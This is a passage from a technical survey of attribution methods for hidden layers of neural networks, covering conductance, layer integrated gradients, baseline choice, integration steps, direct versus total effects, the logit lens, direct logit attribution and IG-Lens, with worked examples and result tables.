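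Theorem 2 extends this to every method that uses a single path chosen independently of the lower part of the network. If that part copies the input, the path has to reproduce integrated gradients for every G. Only the straight line does, and it fails in the example above. By Theorem 3, conductance satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies the fourth because the entries in the table of inputs and units that link a group of units to the wrong inputs are all zero, so the rows and columns of each group have the same total.

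Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show conductance to be the only possible method. Partition consistency adds a constraint only in networks with separate groups of this kind. If every unit depends on every input, the only group is the whole layer, and the axiom requires nothing beyond completeness.

Lundstrom and colleagues' criticism of the 2017 claims about integrated gradients doesn't directly apply to Theorem 1. The 2017 argument relied on a result about paths on which no value reverses direction, while the 2019 proof explicitly allows reversals. But the 2019 proof covers only the grid. Lundstrom and colleagues state a close counterpart for continuous networks only as a conjecture.

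Their repair of the 2017 claim doesn't help conductance either. It also requires that no input receive a negative attribution if moving inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. Conductance can break this requirement in a hidden layer. Suppose h₁ = x rises from 0 to 2 while h₂ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, and the output is h₁·h₂, which is 0 at both ends. h₁ averages 0.5 while h₂ rises, which adds 0.5 to the conductance of h₂, and 1.5 while h₂ falls, which subtracts 1.5. The conductance of h₂ is therefore −1, and that of h₁ is +1.

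A unit with the same value for the input and the baseline thus gets a large negative score. Layer integrated gradients gives both units 0, and returning either one to its baseline value changes nothing. IG-inputs gives +1 to h₁ and 0 to h₂, so it isn't complete. Conductance here describes changes at intermediate inputs that don't affect the final state, so it is a poor choice for explaining how two hidden states differ. Its advantage is consistency with the input attributions.

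### Early experiments on images and text

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and on a small convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Their 2018 version compares the scores of filters with the effect of switching each filter off. For 100 images and 100 sentences, they computed the correlation between the two:

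| Measure | Inception | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Conductance clearly outperforms internal influence, which has a negative correlation in the review network. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the mostly negative values of the word embeddings. Gradient × activation, a much simpler measure, does better than conductance. They call its lead an artefact because switching off one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. That is true, but the similarity also makes gradient × activation a good choice for predicting what happens when a single filter is removed.

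The simpler measure, gradient × activation, is known to overstate some units' contributions. Suppose a unit has the value y = 1.01 and the next layer computes ReLU(y − 1). The output is only 0.01, and the unit's conductance is also 0.01, but gradient × activation gives the unit a score of 1.01.

Dhamdhere and colleagues changed Inception's predicted class by switching off, on average, 3.7 high-conductance filters out of 5,484. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10 filters switched off. When they instead switched off the 10 filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 images. They don't report this count for gradient × activation, which would have been the harder method to beat.

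A second experiment tested whether high-scoring filters can tell classes apart. The researchers chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: dog breeds, boats and ships, and two random sets. They used about 30 images per class to find the filters with the highest scores, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone, and tested it on about 20 further images per class. For text, they used a network that sorts questions by the type of answer, such as a number or a date, with 2,265 questions for selecting filters and 566 for testing. The accuracies in per cent were:

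| Measure | Images, 5 filters | Images, 10 filters | Images, 20 filters | Questions, 5 filters | Questions, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 92.1 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 91.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

With five filters, conductance leads by a wide margin on images. With 20, its lead over gradient × activation is roughly a dozen test images, and on questions all four measures are close. Even with more images, high accuracy would show only that a filter is informative, not that it drives the network's decision, because a filter can help a new classifier separate dogs even if the original network makes little use of it.

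Almost every filter in the review network contributed only to positive verdicts or only to negative ones. For the sentence "this is not good", three filters had high conductance linked to the words "not good". Dhamdhere and colleagues then searched about 4,000 sentences for others in which these filters had high conductance. Many of those contained negations or weakened praise, though there were some stray errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad", and the sentences in which they had high conductance were mostly negations. From reading these examples, the researchers concluded that the network has filters dedicated to negation, but they didn't test this by switching the filters off.

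### The comparison with DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with DeepLIFT, an older method they had helped develop. DeepLIFT also satisfies completeness. It compares each unit's value on the input with its value on a baseline and passes the differences back through the network by fixed rules, without integrating. This makes it fast, but it can give the same input different attributions in two networks that compute the same function.

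The test used a classifier of handwritten digits with an all-black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline values and set them back to those values together. They then compared the change in the target score with the sum of the neurons' attributions. A smaller error means that the attributions predict the effect of the ablation better:

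| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

DeepLIFT with its default rules was more accurate than conductance in both layers, and much more accurate in the second. It was also far faster, although Shrikumar and colleagues say better batching would speed up conductance. Using 100 integration steps instead of 10 didn't reduce conductance's error, so the error comes from the difference between dividing up a total and ablating part of the layer, not from the numerical integration.

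Multiplying the plain gradient by each neuron's difference from its baseline value worked as well as conductance, so integration brought no benefit in this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result because they chose a target score that avoids saturation, the problem integration is meant to solve.

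## Baselines, integration steps and cost inside the network

Layer integrated gradients and conductance both require choosing a baseline and the number of integration steps. Conductance always starts from a baseline input, but layer integrated gradients can start from any hidden vector.

### Four baselines for a hidden layer

Researchers use four kinds of hidden baseline: the state that a baseline input produces, the zero vector, an average state, and the state on a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the actual prompt only in the respect under study.

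Suppose a neuron has the value 5, and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the target score. Its attribution then depends on its value in the baseline state:

| Baseline | Neuron's baseline value | Attribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| State for an empty input | 1 | 8 | What does the neuron add compared with an empty input? |
| Zero vector | 0 | 10 | What does it add compared with being switched off? |
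| Average state | 4 | 2 | What does its departure from its usual value add? |
| State on a counterfactual prompt | 5 | 0 | What does it add to the difference between the two prompts? |

If the baseline is an input, the scores at any cut add up to the same total as the input attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input whose target score is near zero. For text they use all-zero embeddings, because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares sentences made up of mask tokens, which stand for a hidden word, with sentences made up of padding tokens. At 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. At one token, it was about 1.4 for both, so neither is neutral at every length.

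*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) leaves the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text unchanged in the baseline, so these tokens score zero. This works for embeddings, but in a hidden layer the same positions usually get nonzero scores because attention has moved information from the words into them.

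A zero baseline means that a single neuron is off, but zero has no such clear meaning for the residual stream. An average baseline depends on which states are averaged; Nguyen uses the mean over the sequence, while others average over a whole dataset.

A counterfactual prompt gives the narrowest comparison. Comparing "The parents" with "The parent", for example, picks out the parts of the model that respond to grammatical number. Parts that have the same value for both prompts score zero, even if the model could not produce a verb without them. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their states line up position by position.

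Arora and colleagues use counterfactual baselines when they have pairs of prompts and zero baselines when they don't. In their main tests, they replace the parts they leave out with averages. The scores and the tests therefore measure change from different states, which can reduce their agreement even if the scores are accurate. For unpaired prompts, they also tried replacing those parts with zeros, and their overall findings held. Suzuki and colleagues compare baselines for LIG, which measures contributions between tokens within one layer.

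### Why the zero vector fails before a normalization

In a pre-norm transformer, the usual design of recent language models, each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, and so does the unembedding matrix at the end. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size. If we ignore ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, then h, h/2 and h/100 all give the same output:

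G(αh) = G(h) for every α > 0

Every point on the straight line from the zero vector to h is such a multiple, except zero, so the output is the same everywhere else on the line.

This has two effects on the gradients. Lengthening or shortening h changes nothing, so the products of gradient and activation add up to 0. The gradient at αh is also 1/α times the gradient at h, because a small nudge turns a short vector further than a long one. At step k of m, where α = k/m, the gradient is m/k times its value at h. The estimated score of the j-th coordinate is then:

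hⱼ × (1/m) × Σ (m/k) × ∂G/∂hⱼ = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) × hⱼ × ∂G/∂hⱼ

Every score is gradient × activation multiplied by the same factor, which keeps growing as the step count m increases. The scores add up to 0 for any m.

For example, let h = (3, 4), and let the readout divide h by its length, 5, and return the first coordinate. The output is 0.6, and gradient × activation gives 0.384 and −0.384. Integration from zero gives:

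| Steps | Factor | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.82 | 1.47 | −1.47 | 0 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.99 | −1.99 | 0 |

The sum should be 0.6. The missing change occurs very close to zero, where ε matters. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) shows that, ignoring its learned weights, RMSNorm acts there as a linear map with a slope of about 1/√ε. The output therefore rises from 0 to nearly its full value within a tiny part of the path, which the integration steps skip.

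With ε included, the exact integral is complete. If the readout divides by √(h₁² + h₂² + ε) with ε = 0.00001, the exact scores are 3.31 and −2.71, which add up to 0.6. Getting the sum within 5% of that total takes about 16,000 evenly spaced steps.

Even these exact scores are hard to interpret. Each is the sum of gradient × activation multiplied by 8.06, a factor that depends on ε, and a share of the output proportional to the coordinate's square. This second term assigns 0.216 of the 0.6 output to h₁ and 0.384 to h₂, although the readout uses h₂ only to compute the length. Using more integration steps therefore corrects the total but doesn't make the individual scores meaningful.

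Two earlier papers analyze the same loss in the plain gradient. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that passing gradient × input back through LayerNorm multiplies its total by ε/(ε + variance), which is about 0.00001 for a variance of 1 and the ε used above. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the total vanishes as ε approaches zero. It also reports a test on a vision transformer in which the highest-scoring image patches were removed first. On its measure, where higher is better, integrated gradients with 50 steps averaged 36.6 and gradient × input 37.0, compared with 26.9 for a random order. Both papers recommend treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant when computing gradients.

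The derivation is exact (apart from ε) only for the final residual stream of a pre-norm transformer, and holds partly at earlier layers. There, the next block normalizes its copy of the stream, so its input stays the same when the stream shrinks, but the copy that bypasses the block shrinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) divides the gradient in the same way, into a part that passes along the bypass unchanged and a part that goes back through RMSNorm. The sum of the stream and the block's output changes direction as α changes, so the target score can change along the path. The block's output still jumps near α = 0, and the integration steps usually miss that jump.

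The loss is probably greatest where the blocks add vectors much larger than those already in the stream. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that a model of normalized attention blocks without bypasses easily learned to ignore the scale of its input. A full transformer partly learned to do this too, by making its attention outputs larger than the vectors in the stream.

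The derivation doesn't apply to BERT's final state, which is already normalized before the classifier receives it. In other models, using all-zero embeddings as the baseline input may not avoid the problem. Llama's layers, for example, add no constants or position embeddings, so zero embeddings produce a zero state at every layer. An average or counterfactual state usually avoids the problem, because moving along the line from that state to h changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

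### How many steps are enough

The usual check is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the attribution scores and the change in the target score. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, this gap equals the numerical error in the integral that gives this sum.

To measure the change for a hidden layer, one overwrites the layer with its baseline state, runs the rest of the network, and subtracts the result from the actual output. F(x) − F(x′) can be the wrong total for that layer, as in the one-number MLP block.

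*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap for attributions to the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. It used 100 texts from each of three datasets and expressed the gap as a percentage of the change in the output. For BERT-large on news articles, the gap was within 5% for more than 60 of the 100 texts by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000 steps. Some texts still had gaps above 700% at 5,000 steps.

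Adding steps did not always reduce the error. For one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. Makino and colleagues explain that the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and large in a few narrow places, which evenly spaced points can hit or miss. They recommend doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles. With points at k/m, doubling m keeps all the old points, so the earlier gradients can be reused. They also found the Riemann sum consistently more accurate than the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is Captum's default.

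Later work also found that the number of steps needed depends on the model and the input. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, 27.9% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. Image classifiers may need fewer steps, since *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient for AlexNet.

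In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Singhi and Swain (2024) choose where to place the integration points instead of adding more. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the spacing and with how fast the gradient changes, so closer spacing reduces it most where the gradient changes quickly. They report cutting computation by up to a factor of four.

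These figures are for input attributions, and studies of hidden layers generally use fewer steps. Marks et al. and Arora et al. use 10, and Suzuki et al. typically use 32. Mersha and Kalita use 50 and report stable trends at 25, 50 and 100. Fewer steps may be enough in late layers, where less of the network remains before the output, but the normalization example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

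That example also shows why stable scores are weak evidence of convergence. The scores at 25, 50 and 100 steps differ only by a common factor, so their ranking is identical. Their sum still misses the entire change, which is immediately visible in the completeness gap.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate individual scores, because their errors can cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) attributes an image classifier's output to paths through its layers and compares each path's contribution at lower step counts with its value at 512 steps. The total gap was below 1% of the output change even at the lowest step counts. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution, and the lists of top paths overlapped by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. Checking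 the gap and comparing individual scores at two step counts would catch both kinds of error.

### Paths that stay closer to real states

More steps approximate the chosen path better, but they don't make its intermediate states more natural. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients changes the path. From each word, it selects an anchor among the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the word's value and the baseline's. The adjusted embedding is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

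Sanyal and Ren measure how far the points on a path lie from the nearest real word. For BERT on short movie reviews, their two search rules reduced the average distance from 0.302 to 0.249 with one and 0.173 with the other. The rule with the larger distance found more influential words. Removing its top 20% lowered the predicted probability by 0.292, compared with 0.272 for the other rule. For RoBERTa on the longer IMDB reviews, both rules shortened the distance, but the straight line found more influential words than either. Staying close to real words often improves scores, but not always. Aghababaei and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because of the computation it requires and its inconsistent benefit for RoBERTa.

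In a hidden layer, one could record states from many texts and use them as anchors in place of a vocabulary. But the states at different positions depend on each other, so mixing states from different texts may create a combination that no single text would produce.

The method does carry over through conductance, which can be summed along any path of inputs. One could move the embeddings along Sanyal and Ren's path and record the hidden states along it. The scores would remain complete at every cut, up to numerical error, and the hidden states would come from inputs close to real words.

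Sequential integrated gradients, which Aghababaei and colleagues describe, moves one word at a time from a mask token to its actual embedding while the other words stay fixed. This keeps most of the sentence natural but loses completeness. Applied to the positions of a hidden layer, it would be the same as the one-at-a-time procedure, and the computation would grow with the number of tokens.

Nguyen's IG-Lens follows a path through the model's hidden states that starts at the average state and moves to the state after each layer in turn. At each point it applies only the final normalization and unembedding. Each segment's score is the probability at its end minus the probability at its start, so the unnatural states in between don't affect it.

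By default, IG-Lens adds up the observed changes in probability instead of gradients. The sum is exact at any step count, and results with 4 and 64 steps were the same up to rounding. The completeness gap is therefore always zero in this mode and provides no evidence about the quality of the scores. The method also ignores any effect a layer has through later blocks and gives no scores for individual units.

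### Computational cost

Layer integrated gradients with m integration steps needs m forward and m backward passes for one layer. Scoring all L layers separately takes L × m of each. Mersha and Kalita note this for CA-LIG, which they consider most suitable for offline analysis. The layers can't share passes because each needs its own straight-line path. Replacing layer 3's state with an interpolated one produces states in layer 4 that differ from those on layer 4's own path.

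Conductance can share them, because each step's forward pass gives the hidden states of every layer and its backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. IG-inputs shares its passes in the same way. With 50 steps, the numbers of forward and backward passes are:

| Method | One layer | All L layers | 12 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer integrated gradients | m | L × m | 600 | 1,600 |
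| Conductance | m | m | 50 | 50 |
| IG-inputs | m | m | 50 | 50 |

Conductance also needs one forward pass for the baseline. It stores the previous step's hidden states and a running score for every unit, so it uses more memory when it covers all layers at once. Checking completeness takes almost no extra computation, because the scores at every cut should add up to the same F(x) − F(x′). If the sum at one layer is far from this value, the whole run needs more steps.

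An efficient implementation of layer integrated gradients can start each forward pass at the chosen layer instead of at the input. In a 12-layer network, covering all 12 layer outputs then takes 66 layer computations per integration step (11 + 10 + ... + 0) instead of 144. Captum, however, runs the whole model each time.

IG-Lens takes much less compute because it needs no backward passes. After one ordinary run of the model, it computes only the final readout for each recorded state. Arora and colleagues also test a method that replaces the 10 backward passes with a single pass using modified gradients.

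## How to compare one layer with another

The sum of a layer's attributions doesn't show how important the layer is. Every layer that is a cut has the same sum, F(x) − F(x′), under conductance, and also under layer integrated gradients when the baseline states all come from one baseline input.

### Why the totals are equal

A network with one number per layer shows how this happens. It has an embedding h₀ = 1 and two blocks that add their outputs to the residual stream. Block 1 adds h₀, and block 2 adds 2·h₁:

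h₁ = 1 + 1 = 2

h₂ = 2 + 4 = 6

The output is h₂. For a baseline of h₀ = 0, every state is 0 and so is the output. The network is linear, so its gradients are constant:

| State | Change from the baseline | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| h₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| h₂ | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The state grows from layer to layer while its gradient shrinks by the same factor. In a nonlinear network, the gradients vary along the path, but the attributions still add up to the same total at every layer because the two ends of the path always produce the same two outputs.

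Complete attributions with a shared baseline have the same total at every layer, so their totals can't rank layers. A curve of layer relevance that rises and falls, like the one Mersha and Kalita report for CA-LIG, must therefore be computed from something else.

The distribution of attribution within a layer changes with depth. Suppose a left-to-right model completes "The capital of Vietnam is". The final readout uses only the hidden state at the last position, so that position gets all the attribution at the last layer. At the embeddings, "Vietnam" may get a large share. If the share of "Vietnam" drops between two layers while the share of the last position rises, attention has probably moved information from "Vietnam" to the last position between those layers. This comparison shows where the relevant information is at each depth, but it doesn't measure how much each layer contributes.

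The sum of the scores' absolute values differs between layers, but it depends on how much the scores cancel and on the coordinates of the hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Ignoring normalization, one can rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

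For example, suppose a hidden state is (2, 0) and the gradient is constant at (1, −3). With a baseline of zero, its scores are 2 and 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives a state of (1.41, 1.41) and a gradient of (2.83, −1.41), so the scores become 4 and −2. The total is still 2, but the sum of absolute values has risen from 2 to 6. A layer could therefore move up in a ranking based on this sum even though the model computes the same thing as before.

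### Totals with a zero baseline at each layer

Starting each layer from its own zero vector gives different total attributions. Suppose a network adds 3 to its input and then doubles the result. For an input of 1, the hidden state is 4 and the output is 8. Setting the input to zero gives a hidden state of 3 and an output of 6, so the input's total is 8 − 6 = 2. Setting the hidden state to zero gives an output of 0, so its total is 8.

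The hidden state appears four times as important as the input only because setting the hidden state to zero removes the constant 3, while setting the input to zero leaves it in place.

In general, a layer's total is the actual output minus the output for its zero state. The actual output is the same for all layers, so their totals differ only because their zero states produce different outputs. If the layers are cuts, the outputs for their zero states don't depend on the text. For a given target score and number of tokens, the totals therefore rank the layers in the same order for every text, so the ranking doesn't help explain a particular decision. The same is true if researchers replace the zero state with an average state that they compute once over a dataset and reuse.

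### Direct and total effects

Comparing what layers contribute requires scoring each block's output instead of the whole stream. The comparison also depends on whether a block's score includes its influence through later blocks.

In the two-block network, the embedding adds 1 to the final state, block 1 adds 1, and block 2 adds 4. These direct effects add up to the output of 6. The loss from removing a block can differ from its direct effect. Without block 1, h₁ is 1 and block 2 adds only 2, so the output falls by 3, from 6 to 3. Without block 2, the output falls by 4, to 2.

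In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define a block's total effect as the effect of replacing its output and letting all later blocks respond. They define its direct effect the same way, but keep every other block's output at its original value. Block 1 has a total effect of 3 because its output adds 1 directly and causes block 2 to add another 2. Block 2's total effect includes the same 2, so the two total effects add up to 7, more than the whole output.

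Layer integrated gradients and conductance also include what later blocks do with a block's output. They give 3 and 4 for the two block outputs here, the same as the total effects. In a nonlinear network, they only approximate the result of removing a block.

Another way to divide up the output includes later processing and satisfies completeness. It multiplies each block's output by a switch, s₁ or s₂, that goes from 0 to 1, so the network's output becomes (1 + s₁)(1 + 2s₂). Integrated gradients can treat the switches as inputs and raise them together. The gradient averages 2 for s₁ and 3 for s₂, and these averages are the blocks' scores. They add up to 5, the difference between the output with both blocks, 6, and the output without them, 1.

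| Part | Direct effect | Loss when removed | Integration over switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 6 | always on |
| Block 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Block 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 13 | 5 |

Integrating over switches has its own weakness in a real transformer, where blocks at partial strength would create hidden states that no input produces.

The choice of effect can even reverse a ranking. If block 2 adds 0.75·h₁ instead of 2·h₁, it has a larger direct effect than block 1 (1.5 versus 1), but removing it lowers the output by less (1.5 versus 1.75).

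### How the two effects differ in a language model

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Their target score was the logit of the model's most likely next token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For the total effect, they replaced a block's output at the last position with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

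Total and direct effects were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, only the direct effect was substantial, as expected when few blocks remain.

For most prompts and layers, a block's direct effect was larger than the effect of removing it. This is surprising because removing a block takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later blocks. McGrath and colleagues found that later blocks made up for part of the loss. When they replaced the output of attention block 18, for example, the direct effect of attention block 20 grew. They call this self-repair the Hydra effect.

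Some late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less after the researchers replaced an attention block that raised it. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation in the later blocks' direct effects.

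If removing a block causes only a small loss, that is therefore weak evidence that the block did little in the original run. An early block can also be important even if its direct effect is small, because later blocks may depend on it. The findings cover only one model and one kind of task, but they show that the distinction between direct and total effects matters outside artificial examples.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

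The logit lens is a simpler way to follow a decision through the layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the hidden state after some layer, skips all later layers, and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ)))

W is the unembedding matrix, and p(ℓ) contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The formula gives the model's actual prediction when applied to the last layer.

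In the post's results for a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,600 numbers, the earliest layers often gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A good guess usually appeared around the middle layers and was refined by later ones, but the timing varied. In a passage that began two sentences with "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, even though the repeated words were in its input.

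The post suggests two reasons the lens works. Each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which helps keep information in the same coordinates. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors spreading the computation over many small changes. Neither guarantees that the lens will work. A model could rotate its hidden state in every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its predictions would stay the same, but the intermediate readings would be meaningless.

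This problem occurs in practice. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites findings by Belrose and colleagues that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final prediction, but it tends to show the final answer too early on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step.

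Even a clear reading from the logit lens shows only what a fixed readout can extract from a hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the method correlational because the model may not use that information.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to account for the skipped layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state at layer ℓ by a matrix J(ℓ) before the final readout. J(ℓ) contains the gradients of the final hidden states with respect to the state at layer ℓ, averaged over token positions and 1,000 texts, so it approximates the later layers with a single linear map. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves the state unchanged.

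In the two-block network, with the final state itself as the readout, the logit lens gives 1, 2 and 6 for the three states. The Jacobian lens multiplies these values by their gradients, 6, 3 and 1, and gives 6 each time. The totals are equal again because this lens includes the effect of the later layers. In a real model, the readings vary between layers because the gradients depend on the text and the lens uses their average. They help to show which words a state tends to make the model produce, but they aren't shares of one prediction.

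### Direct logit attribution

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the logit lens, which reads the accumulated stream, from direct logit attribution, which reads the output of a single block or attention head. In the two-block network, direct logit attribution gives 1 for the embedding, 1 for block 1 and 4 for block 2.

The method relies on the final hidden state being the sum of the embedding and all block outputs, as Elhage and colleagues describe for transformers without BERT's repeated normalization. The final normalization divides this sum by a number that depends on all the parts together, so the logit can't be split directly into a separate contribution from each part. Researchers therefore fix the divisor at its value from the actual run. Each part then contributes a fixed amount to every logit, and these contributions, plus any constant in the final readout, add up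 to the actual logit.

McGrath and colleagues show that this share is the direct effect of replacing a block's output with zero while holding the divisor fixed. Holding it fixed leaves out how a block that lengthens the final state also shrinks every other block's contribution.

A more serious problem arises when one part of the model removes what another part has written. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write vectors in the opposite direction and remove about 91% of it.

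Janiak and colleagues tested whether this erasure depends on the first head's output. When they subtracted that output from the six heads' input, about 85% of the erasure in the third layer disappeared.

Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts for which direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a high score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head appeared to promote "bottom" over "top". But when they ran the head on 300 unrelated texts instead, its score hardly changed. The same replacement considerably changed the scores of the other highest-scoring heads.

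The head's apparent preference for "bottom" therefore had nothing to do with the cupboard. Across 30 samples of the training text, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the contribution that the method attributed to the first-layer head. The positive and negative shares still add up to the correct total, so checking completeness does not reveal the cancellation. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and replacing the head's output to measure its total effect. Their evidence comes from one head in a very small model, although the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla seem to do something similar.

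### IG-Lens

Nguyen's IG-Lens, which moves from an average state through the states of successive layers, divides the final probability of a token among a chosen set of layers. Let f(h) be the logit-lens probability of the token for a hidden state h. If a and b are two successive states on the path, the score of the layer that produced b is:

Score(b) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + α(b − a)) · (b − a) dα

The symbol ∇f stands for the gradients of f with respect to all entries of the state. The dot means that each gradient is multiplied by the change in its entry and the products are added up. By the same theorem that makes integrated gradients complete, the integral equals f(b) − f(a). With layers 12 to 16 and a baseline state h′, the scores add up to:

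[f(h₁₂) − f(h′)] + [f(h₁₃) − f(h₁₂)] + … + [f(h₁₆) − f(h₁₅)] = f(h₁₆) − f(h′)

Every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain.

Nguyen applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with 16 layers. The model's answer to a question about Vietnam's capital was "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model splits "Hanoi" into the tokens "H" and "anoi". The table shows four of the answer's tokens. The last-layer scores for "is" and "H" were calculated by subtraction from their totals.

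| Predicted token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.591 | 1.000 |

The scores suggest that the start of "Hanoi" becomes readable later than "capital", a word that already appears in the question.

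### What IG-Lens adds to the logit lens

Each IG-Lens score is the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, so the integration adds no information to those readings. The baseline probability of "capital" was almost zero, so a running total of the scores in its table row gives logit-lens probabilities of about 0.96 at layer 12, 0.99 at layer 13, 0.91 at layer 14, 0.99 at layer 15 and 1.00 at layer 16.

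Nguyen argues that the logit lens gives the probability at each layer, not the amount each layer adds. Those amounts can be calculated by taking the difference between consecutive layers. Any bias that Nguyen attributes to the logit lens also affects IG-Lens scores, because those scores come from the same readings.

Layer 12 was the first layer in the chosen set, so its score of 0.959 for "capital" covers everything that changed between the baseline and layer 12, including changes made in the 11 layers before it. The score therefore doesn't mean that layer 12 produced the prediction. If the set had started at layer 15, that layer would have received 0.991. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores depend on the chosen layers. Including every layer solves this problem, but then the method relies on readings from the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

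Nguyen also derives an onset layer, meant to show when the model settles on a token. It is the earliest chosen layer at which the running sum of absolute scores reaches a set fraction of their total, by default one half. For the token "Vietnam" in the answer, layer 12 has a score of 0.504, so the onset is layer 12. With a fraction of 60%, the onset would be layer 14. Nguyen calls this rule preliminary and proposes a version that accounts for the scores' signs.

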